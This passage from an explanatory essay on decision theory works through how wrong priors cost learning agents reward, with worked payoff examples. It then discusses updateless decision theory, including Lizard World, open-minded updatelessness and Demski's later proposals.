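With d = 0.01 and S = 5, the bound is 10 over ten rounds and 40 over twenty. It grows with the square of the number of rounds, H, because H affects both the chance of a departure and the loss that follows. In each round, the wrong prior adds at most 2d to the chance that the agent's choices differ from those it would have made with the right one, so the chance of a departure in any of the H rounds is at most 2Hd. After a departure, the agent may lose up to S in every round, or HS in total. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct problems, with far more actions than rounds, in which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so the square can't be removed in general.

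The loss in a particular problem may be much smaller than the bound. For priors of 0.05 and 0.3, the bound is 250 over ten rounds, although no agent can lose more than 50. A Thompson sampler that starts at 0.05 earns only about 6 less than one that starts at 0.3, because it still tries B occasionally.

The bound covers only algorithms whose choices change slightly when their beliefs change slightly. It excludes a rule that always takes B if the prior gives B any chance of being best, because raising that chance from zero to one in a million would completely change the rule's choices.

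An agent that plans ahead also changes its behaviour abruptly, at p = 0.09, but its expected loss grows steadily from there. A trial of B gains 50 in a good task and loses 5 in a bad one, so an agent with a prior of 0.05 expects a trial to lose 2.25 and doesn't try B. Each percentage point added to the true share of good tasks raises the expected value of a trial by 0.55. At a true share of 30%, the agent misses an expected gain of 11.5 per task. A more patient agent will try B at a lower prior, but it loses more if its prior is still too low. At g = 0.99, an agent with a prior of 0.05 tries B. An agent with a prior of 0.005 doesn't, and at a true share of 30% it misses an expected gain of 146.5 per task.

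Simchowitz and colleagues note that with a very long horizon, a prior that gives the true world some small probability should be enough, because Bayesian algorithms should then converge on the best policy. They are more concerned with short tasks, such as recommending articles to a new visitor who may soon leave the site. The agent at 0.05 also gives the good world some probability, but it discounts later rounds, so it never collects the evidence that would let it converge.

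### Writing the knowledge in

A designer who knows which tasks are good can write this into the agent's prior. The agent then takes the better action immediately and earns 100 in good tasks and 50 in bad ones, or 65 on average. This is 3.5 more than with a learned prior, because the agent no longer loses 5 on a failed trial in the 70% of tasks that are bad. If the designer knows only the overall share of good tasks, the agent earns the same 61.5 as with a learned prior, but it does so from the first task and without needing anyone else's record.

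If the designer wrongly writes that B almost certainly pays 0 everywhere, the agent takes A in every task. It always sees the payoff it expected, so nothing exposes the mistake, and after a million tasks it has lost 11.5 million. If the designer wrongly writes that B is 99% likely to pay 10, the agent tries B, sees a 0 in the first bad task, and returns to A for that task. The designer can then correct the prior. The remaining 1% matters because if the prior had ruled out a payoff of 0, Bayes' rule would give 0/0 when the agent saw one.

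Mistakes about traps can do more harm. Suppose that in bad tasks, trying B once leaves the agent with 0 for the rest of the task. Trying B is then worth only 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. If the designer has wrongly specified that there are no traps, an agent with a learned prior of 0.26 will try B and lose an average of 20 per task compared with always taking A. The agent discovers the mistake only after trying B in its first bad task, but it may be able to avoid the trap in the next task.

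If the designer instead warns of traps that don't exist, the same agent never tries B, since it would need a probability above 0.5 to do so, and it loses 11.5 per task. The false warning does less harm per task than the other mistake, but it can go on forever.

### A teacher who corrects the estimate

A teacher can help without knowing everything in advance. Suppose she tells the agent in each task whether she thinks B is good, and the agent knows that she is right 80% of the time. When she says that B is good, the odds that it is rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 0.17, so the agent tries B. When she says that B is bad, the agent stays with A.

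The teacher correctly recommends B in 24% of tasks, where the agent gains 50, and wrongly recommends it in 14%, where the agent loses 5. The agent averages 61.3, almost as much as with a learned prior, although it still starts each task with a prior of 0.05. A teacher who was right only two times in three could still persuade the agent to try B.

| What the agent relies on | What it does | Average payoff per task |
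|---|---|---|
| Its original prior of 0.05 | Always takes A | 50 |
| A prior learned from others' trials | Tries B once in every task | 61.5 |
| The original prior and a teacher who is right 80% of the time | Tries B when she recommends it | 61.3 |
| A correct written prior for each task | Takes the better action at once | 65 |
| A written prior that B almost certainly pays 0 | Always takes A | 50 |
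| A written prior that B is 99% likely to pay 10 | Tries B once in every task | 61.5 |

These figures assume that bad tasks are harmless apart from the lost round.

### Lizard worlds

All of this applies to agents that update on what they learn. An updateless agent depends more heavily on its prior. Dai expects a reasonable prior to give little weight to arbitrary promises of heaven and threats of hell, and leaves the problem of finding one to philosophy. Demski replies that updating agents have ways to handle such hypotheses that updateless agents lack.

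*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives the example of Lizard World. The agent's prior gives equal probability to life on Earth and life among lizards. The lizards greatly reward agents whose policy is to update on what they see and ignore bargains with worlds they have ruled out, except for the lizards' own offer. The agent is in fact on Earth, where Omega offers it the usual counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950. If the lizards' reward is larger than this, the updateless agent refuses to pay, although it can see that it is on Earth. If the prior gives Lizard World only one chance in a thousand, the reward has to be above about 4.9 million to have the same effect.

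An updating agent can use evidence against a hell hypothesis. If the hypothesis predicts a warning sign each week with probability 1/2, and its rivals predict none, ten weeks without a sign divide its odds by 1,024. Evidence can't help an updateless agent against Lizard World in this way, because the agent has already ruled out being there and still counts the lizards' reward in full.

A simplicity prior also helps an updating agent, since it gives little weight to a hell that punishes only one particular action on Earth. Demski doubts that simplicity would rule out Lizard World. The lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds, in which case the description wouldn't need extra bits to pick out Earth.

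Demski sees a possible limit here if payoffs are bounded. Lizards who divide a fixed reward among a thousand worlds can offer only a thousandth of it for behaviour on Earth. But they could instead give the whole reward only to agents that refuse such bargains in every other world, so a single payment to Omega on Earth would forfeit all of it.

A teacher can correct an updating agent's estimates directly, as in the example with B. She can also convince an updateless agent that it is on Earth and that no lizard will ever visit it, but this doesn't lower the prior weight of Lizard World, so the agent still refuses to pay.

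This argument doesn't refute Dai's main claim, since a prior that gave almost no weight to lizards would solve the problem. But an updating agent can later correct much of a poor prior if it gets evidence or advice, whereas an updateless agent needs a good prior from the start. This makes the philosophical task Dai describes more urgent.

### Whether opposite worlds cancel out

The lizards would matter less if other worlds rewarded the opposite behaviour, and Demski conceded in response to this objection that he had overstated the problem. He now expects that other possible worlds will often influence an updateless agent with a broad prior more than what it knows about its own world does, unless someone has designed the prior to prevent this.

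Even if the lizards' rewards nearly cancel out, the agent may still refuse to pay Omega when those rewards are large. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 0.0010 to lizards who reward refusing and 0.0009 to lizards who reward paying. If each kind offers 10 million, the lizards give refusing a net advantage of 1,000, which is less than the 4,950 gained from paying on Earth, so the agent pays. If each offers 100 million, the net advantage is 10,000, and the agent refuses.

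A designer could also write a restriction into the prior so that no world can influence decisions in another forever. Demski compares this to assuming that there are no traps, which nobody believes but theorists may need to assume to study learning at all. The imaginary critic in his essay objects that the restriction amounts to advising people to be delusional unless reality limits such connections. Demski suspects that agents with limited computing power may get some restriction automatically, because they can believe in only finitely many specific connections at a time.

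### Revising the prior

Another option is to let the agent replace its prior when it discovers that the prior left out a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose this in *Open-minded updatelessness*. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known about that possibility, and switches to the policy that this prior rates best. Bayes' rule can't make this change, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses the agent already has.

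Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her perfectly. If she is the kind of person who never swerves, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he drives on, he drives on and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. Alice therefore decides never to swerve. Then she sees the other driver coming straight at her and considers for the first time that he might be crazy and drive on whatever she does.

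| Probability that he is crazy | Never swerve | Swerve if he drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −1 |

If Alice now thinks that she should have given this possibility a probability of 0.2, her revised policy is to swerve. But a normal driver can exploit her open-mindedness by driving on to make her think of crazy drivers, knowing that she will then swerve. She gets −1 from him instead of 0.

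Macé and colleagues show that no agent can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy its revised prior rates best. They prefer an agent that follows its revised prior and accepts some exploitation. In the table, Alice loses 1 on average at a probability of 0.2, which is better than losing 2 by refusing to be exploited.

Demski gives a different argument for revising priors. Suppose designers know exactly what they want an updateless agent to achieve and need only choose its prior. A broad prior would make the agent serve worlds they don't believe in, so they would rather give it their own prior, but they don't know exactly what that is. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to disaster, they would want the agent to find out which one was theirs and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same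 position when they try to work out which prior they endorse.

A commenter replies that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. For example, suppose one envelope contains $100, another costs $10,000 to open, and a long calculation shows which is which. If the agent has time, it does the calculation and opens the envelope with $100. Otherwise it opens neither, because a random choice would lose $4,950 on average. Demski accepts that this works when each hypothesis concerns only what happens in its own world. It can fail with the nosy neighbours described earlier, which are hypotheses that also concern what happens in other worlds.

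### What to keep when the prior changes

Revising the prior can also help an agent that never tries B. Suppose its odds of 1 to 19 for the good world come from an old note saying that B yields nothing. The agent then realizes that the note may have been written by a rival who benefits when others avoid B. This makes the note weaker evidence, so the odds of the good world should rise, perhaps enough for the agent to try B.

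A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism would not allow this change. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the rule requires it to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, so the odds here would stay at 1 to 19. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* uses counterexamples to argue that this rule is compelling only under its supporters' assumptions and isn't a general requirement of rationality. Macé and colleagues likewise note that a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones.

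Without the rule, an agent is freer both to correct a bad prior and to spoil a good one. Adding hypotheses along the way can also weaken theoretical guarantees about learning. Sterkenburg and de Heide show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that one well-known method for adding hypotheses loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, and they offer a modified method that keeps a version of it.

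Macé and colleagues would also let an agent revise its prior when it discovers better principles for choosing one. This brings their proposal closer to Dai's view, since philosophical reflection could then improve a prior that the agent was already acting on.

### Later proposals

Demski has since looked for conditions under which an updateless agent would use evidence without having to revise its prior. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) changes counterfactual mugging so that Omega's coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely at first. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. Before the official toss, Omega shows the agent some practice tosses.

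The agent uses the evidence from the practice tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning takes it into account. Suppose all 20 practice tosses land heads, which puts the chance of another heads at 21/22. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these tosses, the agent refuses, because paying costs about $9.50 on average and brings in about $4.50. If Omega instead considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent pays as if the coin were fair.

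Demski and colleagues want an agent with limited computing power to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way. They call such an agent's prior "terrible" because its beliefs before it has had time to think can be almost anything. They don't yet know how to make an agent treat its calculations this way, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent thinks for longer. Kosoy's proposal, by contrast, treats physical and logical facts differently.

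*Understanding Trust* also sketches proofs that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself. Demski had described this as an open question in 2024. The simplest proof covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, and assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. The agent judges every change by its existing prior, so the result holds for bad priors as well as good ones.

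In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski returns to nosy neighbours and the example of rainbows and puppies. He explains the underlying idea in a later essay, *Coherent Care*. The agent sorts possible worlds into groups according to what it might care about, and rejects a policy if another would be better for some group and worse for none. If all worlds are in one group, this is ordinary updateless decision theory.

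This condition alone still allows the agent to make rainbows everywhere, since any other policy is worse for the rainbow group. Maximizing the product of the groups' values, as in the earlier bargaining example, would rule this out. Making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 to the rainbow group and 0 to the other, so the product is 0. Making what matters in each world gives 100 × 90 = 9,000.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* points out a difficulty with groups that want exactly opposite things. Any policy change that affects them helps one and hurts the other, so it can't be better for some group and worse for none. Two opposite kinds of lizards with equal weights would cancel out in an ordinary average, but here they could block an improvement for everyone else.

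*Coherent Care* also acknowledges that needing a prior is a real drawback of updateless decision theory. A decision problem specifies what an agent believes when it has to choose, which is enough for a theory that updates. An updateless theory also requires a description of what the agent believed at the start, including which mathematical truths it already knew. Demski suggests that the agent could carry its prior along with its current beliefs, so that both can change over time. He regards this as a form of open-minded updatelessness. The reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes that approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.
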